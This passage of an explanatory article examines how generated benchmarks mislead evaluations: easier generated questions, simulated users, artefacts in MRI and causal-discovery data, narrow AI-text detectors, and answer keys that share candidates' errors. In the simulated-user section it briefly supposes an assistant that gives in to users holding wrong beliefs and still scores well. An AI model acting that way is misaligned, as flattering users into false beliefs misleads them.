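To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept the valid generated questions for which at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer. They gave five models both versions of each test. CondaQA is scored by accuracy, and DROP is scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the right answer.

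| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, though chance could account for some of the reordering because the generated version had only 59 questions, each worth 1.7 points. But Llama scored lower on the generated version under a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for the original passage and three edited versions. It did so for 51.2% of the original questions and 36.4% of the generated ones.

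The sample of original DROP questions was unusually hard, so the gap of 17 to 24 points probably overstates the difference. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The CondaQA sample gave results similar to the full set's, so its smaller gap is better evidence. The original tests also don't represent everyday use. DROP's crowdworkers, for example, had to write questions that an older model could not answer.

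Gill and colleagues suggest that the steps and filters used to make the questions valid may also have made them easier. On CondaQA, the crowdworkers' questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18, the reverse of the pattern in Warsaw. People write short questions when they want a quick answer, but may write long ones when they are paid to write a difficult test. A team therefore can't make a generated test realistic just by adjusting its length.

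Asking the generator for harder questions may not work well either. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing exam. All of them struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Keeping only the tasks models often fail, as *BenchEvolver* does, makes a test harder, but it cannot add kinds of tasks the generator never produced.

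### Simulated users who are too helpful

When a candidate is an agent that talks to people, the generator often plays the user, and it can leave out things that real users do even if every task is realistic. In the benchmark τ-bench, for example, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

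Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people. They kept the same 165 tasks and agent, GPT-5.2, and compared the results with those from 31 simulators. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models simulated the customers, and the highest was 77.8%.

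One task involved returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in complete sentences and said it didn't have the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Across all conversations, 29% of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

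Part of the 14-point gap may come from the experiment itself. The participants were acting out written instructions, and anyone who misread them could cause a failure that wasn't the agent's fault. Participants also considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, so the check was a poor guide to customer satisfaction. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with the human participants, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions.

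Prompting GPT-5-mini to act more like a person did not make it more similar to people overall in a small trial of 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues told the model to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, as people do. But it expressed too much uncertainty, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

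A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as both agent and customer, so the candidate and the test shared a generator. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

The overall difference was modest, but some groups of tasks differed more. The agent's success rate with people was 30.8% on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with the simulator. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks was probably due to chance, since the researchers sorted tasks by only five runs each, and the agent would tend to do better on another attempt at a task it had failed five times through bad luck.

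The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The simulator predicted results less accurately for the first group, so a test that relied on it would have hidden much of this difference.

The gap was wider in a medical study. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in everyday medical scenarios, most of them with help from one of three language models. Using the same three models, simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while people did so in fewer than 34.5%. On this measure, the simulated scores for individual scenarios had no relationship to the human scores, so they could not have shown which scenarios people would find difficult. In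 a sample of 30 human conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Simulated users may also stay in conversations that real people would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and real ones 45%. The simulation was least accurate for customers who decided not to buy, which matters if a team is choosing between sales agents.

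Some simulated users look convincing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of sessions and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They judged only whether the sessions looked real, so an agent might still succeed more often with simulated users than with real ones.

Newer models still have the problem, but they differ considerably. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and asked models to write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna's simulated users pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

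Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. It disputed 49% of the challenges that another model judged incorrect and 21% of those judged correct. It sometimes even corrected the mistaken belief it was supposed to hold. A test built with Luna would contain too few users who stick to a wrong opinion, so an assistant that gives in to such users could score well. Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to challenges more like real users, although they pushed back too often overall.

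## Patterns in generated data that candidates can exploit

A generator can also put patterns into its tasks that real tasks lack. Suppose the model that writes the support tickets mentions an invoice number in nearly every billing ticket and in no other kind. A prompt that uses invoice numbers to identify billing problems will score very well on these tickets, but fail when a real customer writes "you took my money twice". Correcting the answer key would not help, because the prompt's answers are correct for the generated tickets, and the error comes entirely from how those tickets differ from real ones.

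Researchers in physics and medical imaging ran into this problem long before language models. Their examples are easier to analyse because the researchers can write down the process that made the data.

### The inverse crime

Solving an inverse problem means finding a cause from its measured effects, such as the shape of an object from the sound waves it scatters. To test a method, researchers often choose an object, compute the measurements it would produce, and check whether the method recovers the object. In a 1992 textbook on scattering, the mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress warned against computing the measurements with the same physical model that the method uses. They called doing so the inverse crime, and wanted the two models to have "no connection".

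Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, reduced the question to one unknown number and one measurement. Let φ be the true value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and suppose the physical system produces the measurement

d = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂φ²

The method searches for a value ε at which its own formula gives the same *d*. If the method uses only the linear part, a₀ + a₁ε, its answer is

ε = φ + (a₂/a₁)φ²

and its relative error is |(a₂/a₁)φ|.

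For example, if a₀ = 0, a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1 and the true value is 0.4, the measurement is 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24. The linear method returns 0.24, which is 40% too low. A researcher who believes the linear formula might also use it to generate the test data. The measurement would then be 0.4, and the method would return 0.4. It would be exactly right for every other value too, so it would get a perfect score despite its 40% error on the real system.

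| Formula that makes the data | Formula in the method | Measurement | Answer (truth: 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic | Linear | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Quadratic | Quadratic | 0.24 | 0.4 or 0.6 |

The last row is the basis of Wirgin's defence of the inverse crime. When both formulas are quadratic, the equation has two solutions, φ and −φ − a₁/a₂. Here they are 0.4 and 0.6, and both produce a measurement of 0.24. The matched test therefore shows that no method can determine the right answer from this measurement alone. Testing the linear method would not reveal this ambiguity, because that method always gives a single answer.

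Wirgin's physical example is locating a flat mirror by reflecting a wave off it. At any one frequency, positions half a wavelength apart give the same reading. The matched calculation shows this ambiguity and that a measurement at a second frequency can resolve it.

Wirgin advised against using an unconnected model when accuracy matters, because the error grows with the difference between the model's formula and the one that generated the data. This is reasonable advice for choosing a method when the physics is known, but it doesn't make a matched score trustworthy, because nobody can choose the formula that real measurements follow. Failing a matched test means something is wrong with the method or the measurements, but a method that passes may still fail on real data.

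Many researchers now follow part of Colton and Kress's advice by computing the test data on a finer grid. *VASTO* (2026), which reconstructs blood vessels and the flow inside them from scans, used a grid of 160 × 160 cells to make the data and one of 80 × 80 to reconstruct. Even with the correct vessel, the coarser model's output differed from the data by 1.2%. Both grids used the same physical equations, however, so an error in the equations would affect the data and the reconstruction equally and go unnoticed.

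In *AdjointFlow*, Hanold, Boffi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a change of solver affects a neural network that reconstructs an object from the waves it scatters. They trained the network on data from an eighth-order solver and tested it on data from lower-order solvers, whose numerical error shrinks more slowly as the grid gets finer. The table gives the relative error of the reconstructions.

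| Test objects | Eighth order (as in training) | Sixth order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepp–Logan phantoms (simplified brains) | 0.379% | 0.382% | 0.726% |
| Small triangles | 1.108% | 1.122% | 1.112% |
| Overlapping squares | 1.143% | 1.150% | 1.242% |

The error nearly doubled in one case and changed little in the others, so the network was not relying heavily on the numerical quirks of its training solver. But the three solvers are versions of one scheme for one equation, so this was a mild test. Adding 10% random noise to the measurements increased the error much more, to 2.8% on the phantoms and from 3.4% to 21.6% on a set of brain scans.

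### Hidden processing in public MRI data

Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) found in *Implicit data crimes* that researchers can commit something like the inverse crime when they reuse public MRI images, even without running a physical simulation.

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how much coarse and fine detail the image contains, and a computer converts them into a picture. Measuring all the frequencies takes a long time, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the picture from a fraction of them. This work requires raw measurements, which few databases offer. Many more offer finished images, so researchers often download those, convert them back into frequencies, discard most of the frequencies and test how well an algorithm restores the image.

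The finished images have already been processed in ways that make this task easier. Many commercial scanners enlarge the image by adding zeros around the measured frequencies, a step called zero-padding. The real measurements then occupy only the centre of a larger grid, where the usual sampling patterns take most of their samples. When Shimron and colleagues simulated sampling 17% of the grid with the common twofold padding, the algorithm received 24% or 38% of the real measurements, depending on how strongly the pattern favoured the centre.

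JPEG compression has a similar effect for a different reason. It discards detail, leaving a simpler image that is easier to reconstruct. Researchers then compare the reconstruction with the same compressed image, so the missing detail never counts as an error.

To isolate these effects, Shimron and colleagues processed raw measurements themselves to make several versions of the same knee scans. They tuned, trained and tested three kinds of algorithm separately on each version, so the differences in error came from the processing rather than from the scans or unsuitable settings.

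Twofold padding reduced the measured error by 26–42%, and the heaviest JPEG compression by 15–67%. (The paper's abstract puts the maximum at 48%, but one JPEG result is larger.) These improvements are artificial. A neural network trained on padded data performed 47% worse when applied to unpadded data.

Shimron and colleagues accept that processed data are sometimes good enough for comparing algorithms, as is commonly argued, because all the algorithms benefit. But they point out that researchers also compare absolute figures across papers. An algorithm tested on processed data might seem to make scans ten times faster when it really makes them only twice as fast, and a careful competitor who used raw data would look worse.

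The paper's results show that padding can also change how methods compare. Under one sampling pattern, the neural network and compressed sensing, an older technique, had the same error on unpadded data, 0.0131. On padded data, the network's error was 0.0081 and compressed sensing's was 0.0098, so the network appeared 17% better.

### Variances that give away the causal order

Causal discovery algorithms are used to infer from data which variables cause which. Researchers rarely know the true causes in a real system, so they usually test these algorithms on simulated data. A typical simulation draws a random graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each arrow a random weight. It then computes each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise.

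*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that an algorithm can often infer the causal order of such data from the variances alone. The paper defined varsortability as the share of directed paths in the graph that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that variance always rises from cause to effect, while 0.5 means that variance does not help determine the order.

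Variance tends to rise because each effect inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own. If *B* = *wA* + *N*, where *w* is the weight and *N* is noise independent of *A*, then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(N)

In a chain of three variables with weights of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1, the variances are 1, 3.25 and 8.31. Variance can fall from one variable to the next if the weight is below 1 and the new noise is small, but this is unlikely under common simulation settings. These use weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute size, so two thirds are above 1. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in the graphs that Reisach and colleagues simulated.

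Sortnregress is a deliberately simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, using a form of regression that drops weak links. On simulated graphs of 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods.

NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest squared prediction error, and one version of GOLEM uses a closely related measure. Nobody designed these methods to sort by variance. For the first two variables of the chain, the correct graph, A → B, has a total error of 2, which is the variance of A, which has no cause, plus the variance of the noise in B. The reversed graph has a total error of 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so the correct graph has the lower error.

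This success depends on the units. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance from 1 to 100. The error is then 101 for the correct graph and 34 for the reversed one, so the wrong graph scores better, although the causal relation is the same.

Standardising the data, or rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, makes the two errors equal. NOTEARS and the related version of GOLEM did far worse on standardised data, and sortnregress did no better than a random order. Another version of GOLEM, which allows for unequal noise, improved but still did not recover the true graph. On a real dataset of protein signals, varsortability was only 0.57, and the algorithms did not show the consistent pattern seen in the simulations.

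Standardising also doesn't remove every clue. In the three-variable chain, the correlation rises from 0.83 for the first pair to 0.94 for the second, and rescaling doesn't change correlations. Reisach and colleagues showed that they could use a rule based on this increase to identify the direction of a simulated chain more often than chance.

In 2023 Reisach and co-authors described a broader version of this pattern, R²-sortability, in which the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain tends to rise along the causal order. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) notes that researchers cannot remove this pattern after generating the data, and proposes a different way to simulate the data. Some papers now report the patterns alongside their results. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025), for instance,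 used the new simulation design and tested its method at several levels of R²-sortability.

Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks should remove these patterns. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* cites work by Lohse and Wahl on two real datasets, one of river flow and one from a laboratory apparatus, which were at opposite extremes of sortability, and takes this as a sign that the simulated patterns are unrealistic. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) also cite Lohse and Wahl, but as evidence that some real data may be sortable, and ask why algorithms shouldn't use the pattern where it exists.

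Kugler and colleagues also argue that removing one artificial pattern introduces another. For example, one newer benchmark standardises variables during the simulation, which reduces varsortability but makes it more likely that a real causal link leaves almost no correlation in the data. This puts algorithms that rely on correlations at a disadvantage. Kugler and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers can never eliminate such artefacts.

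In experiments by Kugler and colleagues, the apparently neutral choice of graph type decided which of two algorithms did better. FLOP finds links between variables but can determine only some of their directions, so the researchers assigned the rest at random. DirectLiNGAM can in principle determine every direction when the noise has a suitable shape, as it did here. FLOP still did better on sparse random graphs of 50 variables, because few directions were left to chance. DirectLiNGAM did better on simple chains, where FLOP can determine no directions.

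The conjecture is unproved. Even if it is right, some benchmarks will be more misleading than others, because a pattern inflates a score only to the extent that real data lack it. Sorting by variance would be a sound method for a hydrologist whose measurements became more variable downstream, but it would work poorly on the protein data.

### Detectors that learn one generator's quirks

A detector of AI-generated text or images is supposed to pick up traces of how its input was made. Some traces are common to AI output in general, while others are specific to one model or dataset. If the training and test examples come from the same source, the detector will score highly whichever kind it relies on.

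Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on measurable features of writing, such as sentence length and the variety of parts of speech. Their best detector for the PAN CLEF benchmark missed only 2% of that benchmark's AI-generated texts. They then tested this detector and their best one for a second benchmark, COLING, on texts from three newer models. The table shows the share of AI-generated texts that each detector misclassified as human.

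| Source of the texts | Detector trained on PAN CLEF | Detector trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |

The detectors had nearly opposite weaknesses, so neither had learned a general sign of machine writing. The low miss rates may also overstate the detectors' accuracy, because this test contained no human texts, and a detector that labels almost everything AI-generated would miss very little. On a sample of 10,000 texts from its own benchmark, the COLING detector wrongly labelled 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI-generated.

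The COLING detector relied most on the number of paragraphs. Among the texts it classified correctly, AI-generated texts had a median of one paragraph and human texts had a median of 17. Paragraph breaks depend on formatting as much as on who wrote the text, and the detector often misclassified single-paragraph human texts.

Image detectors can fail even more sharply when the generator changes. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on scientific figures generated by Google's Nano Banana scored 97.57% on that model's figures and 28.40% on figures from a GPT model. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) found that every detector it tested did worse on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator missing from the original test. The detection rate of one of them, ResNet-18, fell by 51 percentage points on AI images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its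 success rates on AI and human images, fell by 25.7 points. That is about half of 51, so its success rate on human paintings barely changed.

The size of the drop depends on the detector as well as the data. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained several detectors on images from a single generator and tested them on images from other generators. Three detectors that used conventional image-recognition networks reached 61–62% accuracy, while one built on CLIP, a model already trained to match images with text, reached about 87%. *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026) describes this kind of test, with training on one generator and testing on many, as the standard procedure for image detectors.

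Switching to a new generator does not always lower a detector's score by much. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained a text detector on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on five other language models answering the same kind of question. The detector rated a random AI-generated text as more machine-like than a random human one between 97.6% and 99.3% of the time. This measure is more forgiving than the share of texts missed, because it doesn't require a fixed cut-off between human and AI. The five models were also fairly small and old. In the same study, changing the subject matter did more harm, and another detector fell to roughly chance on a different collection of questions.

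In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) varied the model, subject matter and prompt separately. They first removed obvious giveaways from the generated texts, such as openings like "Certainly!", but their detectors were still nearly perfect under their training conditions. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from a Llama model, while most other changes of model reduced performance less. Changing the subject matter caused the largest drop, and accuracy fell as low as 57% when a detector trained on scientific abstracts judged news articles.

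Most changes of prompt made little difference to the detectors' accuracy. The exception was a prompt with three human-written examples for the model to follow. Accuracy fell to 80–89% when detectors had to generalise to or from texts written with that prompt, even though the model and subject matter stayed the same.

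## Answer keys and tests that repeat the candidates' mistakes

The answer key has the wrong category for 100 of the engineer's 1,000 generated tickets. A prompt that sorted every ticket correctly would score 90%, while a prompt that always matched the key would score 100%. A shared error, where the candidate's answer and the key's are wrong in the same way, is indistinguishable from a correct answer in the results. More realistic tickets would not prevent this, because the errors are in the key.

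### How often two parties make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two error-prone parties both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each party accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. Then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

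The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the two parties tend to fail on the same claims. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the actual overlap minus the chance overlap, divided by the square root shown here.

Suppose a candidate accepts 10% of false claims and the answer key accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. The overlap can be at most 5%, which happens when the candidate repeats every one of the key's errors, a correlation of about 0.69. With independent errors, the candidate disagrees with the key on 90% of the key's mistakes, so a reviewer could find those mistakes by checking the disagreements. At the maximum overlap, the candidate agrees with the key on all of its mistakes, so checking disagreements would reveal none of them. A team that knows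 only the two error rates can't tell which situation it is in.

Tickets have more than two possible categories, so the prompt and the key can both be wrong without giving the same answer. The formula gives the share of tickets on which both are wrong, but only those where they agree raise the score. In the ticket example, the key is wrong on 10% of tickets and the winning prompt on 20%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 20 of the 1,000. They are actually both wrong on 80, a correlation of 0.5, and give the same wrong category on 70 of those. The support staff's classifier is also wrong on 20%, but it and the key are both wrong on only 25 tickets, a correlation of 0.04, and give the same wrong category on 5.

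### Models that take their own tests

Yuan and colleagues had language models take tests the models had written themselves, which gives an idea of how much shared errors matter in practice. They define a model's self-bias as its score on its own test divided by the average score of reference models on that test, minus the same ratio on a human-written benchmark. For example, a model might score 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on the human-written benchmark, where they also average 50%. The ratios are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. Dividing by the average keeps an easy test from counting as bias, but it also hides any inflation shared by all the models, so self-bias can be small even when every score is too high.

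Yuan and colleagues ran three further comparisons, each meant to isolate one possible cause of the average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

| Cause | Questions | Answers | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Written by people | From the model | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | From the model, then reworded to remove its style | From human annotators | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
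| Language style | Written by people, then reworded by the model | From human annotators | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the three causes' combined effects. Added together, these effects exceed the directly measured self-bias by about a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding, so the causes must overlap or interact. The 67% and 80% figures are therefore only rough estimates of how much wrong labels contribute.

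The question-domain comparison used OpenAI's o3-mini model in place of human annotators, because having people reword and label all the generated questions was impractical. If o3-mini made some of the same mistakes as a tested model, the tested model got credit for them, and that credit was counted as an effect of the choice of questions. The wrong-label comparison is less exposed because the human-written benchmarks already came with questions and answers.

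o3-mini judged 87.7% of the models' labels on their own mathematics tests to be correct, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B. It would have missed any errors that it shared with those models. Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias by combining labels and tests from several models. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and more accurate models would mislabel fewer of the same questions.

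### Tests written after the code

When the candidates are programs, the answer key is usually a set of tests. Each test runs the program on some input and compares the result with an expected output. People often ask a coding assistant for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. If the program contains a mistake, that mistake is in the model's context when it generates the expected outputs.

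Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small GPT models. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers ran the programs on the benchmarks' own tests and kept those that gave at least one wrong output, except any that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining faults were harder to find than usual.

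The models then wrote tests under two conditions. In one, the conversation already contained the task and the faulty program, as if the model had just written the program. In the other, the model started a new conversation and saw only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if the faulty program failed it and the benchmark's correct solution passed.

Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written independently. The difference ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

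Seeing the program was apparently enough to cause the problem. Adding the faulty program to the task description in a new conversation lowered the detection rate by an average of 13.2 points. Removing the description then lowered it by only another 1.9 points, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the program once they could see it.

When the models could see the program, asking them to reason step by step or verify their own tests still left detection 13.4 points below what they achieved from the task description alone. With self-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, but these caught fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

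Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they exercised explains the results, and the amount of code was nearly the same for most methods. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that the faulty program and the correct one behaved differently on the test's input. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than the others, yet they caught more. Many of the tests written after the code probably triggered faults but listed the faulty behaviour as the expected output, though the researchers did not check the expected outputs directly.

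*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between triggering faults and catching them. The study collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models and selected generated tests that exercised as much of the code as possible. The tests triggered 32–39% of the faults but caught only 1–2%, because the expected outputs were wrong. When models worked out the expected outputs from the task description without seeing the program, detection improved by only about 6.6 points.

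These rates are low partly because the researchers chose difficult faults. They started with 73,785 faulty programs, removed 43,272 that almost any test would expose, and kept only the most difficult one for each task. Generated tests would catch a much larger share of ordinary mistakes.

Starting a new conversation is an easy improvement, but the independent tests in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those faults probably appear only on unusual inputs that any tester might overlook. Others may go undetected because the model misunderstands the task in the same way when writing the program and the tests. The study can't separate these explanations because no model wrote tests for another model's programs.

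### Missing requirements and missing inputs

A program and its tests can also share an error because the task description leaves something out. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) gives the example of a one-line request for a function that turns "a-b" into the list of whole numbers from *a* to *b*. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote careful code that rejected reversed ranges such as "5-1" with a clear message, but crashed with an obscure error on malformed input such as "1-2-3". The request didn't mention malformed input, so a tester who had read only the request might not have thought of it either.

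Haeri and Ghelichi gave some testers only the request and others a full specification as well. All of them worked out the expected outputs from the text, never from the program. A tester given the specification as an ordinary paragraph caught 27 of 30 bugs, while one that had no specification and was asked to plan which cases to cover caught 2.

The researchers also used the tests to repair the programs. Tests based on the specification led to correct programs 38 percentage points more often than tests from a model that had seen only the request, even though that model was told to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. The tests written without the specification also wrongly failed 33% of programs that were already correct, while the tests based on the specification failed none of them. Combining eight sets of tests written without the specification still left most of the gap.

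Tests written by a different model could have the same gap as the program, because switching models would not supply the missing requirement. However, Haeri and Ghelichi wrote most of the tasks themselves and deliberately left requirements out of the requests. On well-specified algorithm problems, the extra specification made no difference. The 38-point gain therefore applies to vague requests, which are common in practice.

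Even when every expected output is right, tests can pass faulty programs if they lack the inputs on which those programs fail. LiveCodeBench uses language models to generate test inputs and a correct solution to compute the outputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of these solutions for medium problems and 40% for hard ones. These are percentages of the solutions that had passed, not of the problems with faulty tests.

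The results were worse when models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 programming-contest problems, with an average of about 37 incorrect user submissions per problem. Models wrote 50 tests for each problem, and the researchers removed most of them because their outputs were wrong. The remaining tests often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect submissions, and they caught all of the incorrect submissions for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions also did substantially better on these tests than on the official tests published by one contest site.

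Ma and colleagues found that errors in model-written programs resembled one another, while people's errors varied much more. Tests built from model-generated data also missed human-written bugs more often than they appeared to miss model-written ones. However, the LeetCode results show that the tests still missed many errors in model-written programs, so they may not be suitable for testing model-written candidates either.

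Adding more tests of the same kind has limited value because the tests tend to catch the same faults. If the average correlation between tests is ρ, *n* tests are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. For example, if each test has a 20% chance of catching a certain fault and the correlation is 0.25, even an unlimited number of tests is worth only four independent ones. They would catch the fault about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The formula is an approximation, but the detection rates that Ma and colleagues measured levelled off in the same way as they added tests.

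### Using a model from another family

A common remedy is to have one company's model produce the candidates and another company's model write the answer key. This works less well than it might seem, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

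| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Coming from the same company made only a small difference. It raised agreement by 2.2 points on Helm after accounting for the models' accuracy, and by 6.6 points on HuggingFace after also accounting for features such as shared architecture. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. If a team switches to a better model from another company, the new model will therefore make fewer errors, but they may be more like the generator's.

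Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options tempt almost anyone. Mistakes in a leaderboard's answer key would also raise the figures, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for tempting options by comparing each pair's shared wrong answers with how often other models chose those answers.

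Tieman and Markou then asked whether the way models write could predict which pairs share errors. They collected 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together, which indicates how much structure they have in common. Pairs whose responses had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. In majority votes, groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

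Gorbett and colleagues tested the remedy more directly. They had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether claims were true, and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted. The judgements in this comparison came from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

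The formula shows why the improvement was so small. Suppose both parties accept 20% of false claims. The chance term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, whatever the correlation. The other term is 0.36 × 16% = 5.8% within a family and 0.26 × 16% = 4.2% across families, so switching to a second party from another family lowers the total from 9.8% to 8.2%. Choosing a more accurate second party would help more. With a 10% error rate, the total would be 6.3% even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

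The measured improvement was smaller than in this example, partly because two of the families had only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average, which raised the chance term. The table omits them and shows two kinds of probe, which separate true claims from false ones in different ways.

| Probe | Pairs | Correlation | Chance term | Correlation term | False agreement |
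|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

With the logistic probe, changing families made no difference to false agreement. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn more by measuring the errors of the two models it plans to use than by checking which companies made them. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that can detect some shared errors without labelled data. They did not test the effect of changing families on written answers, and they note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's text.

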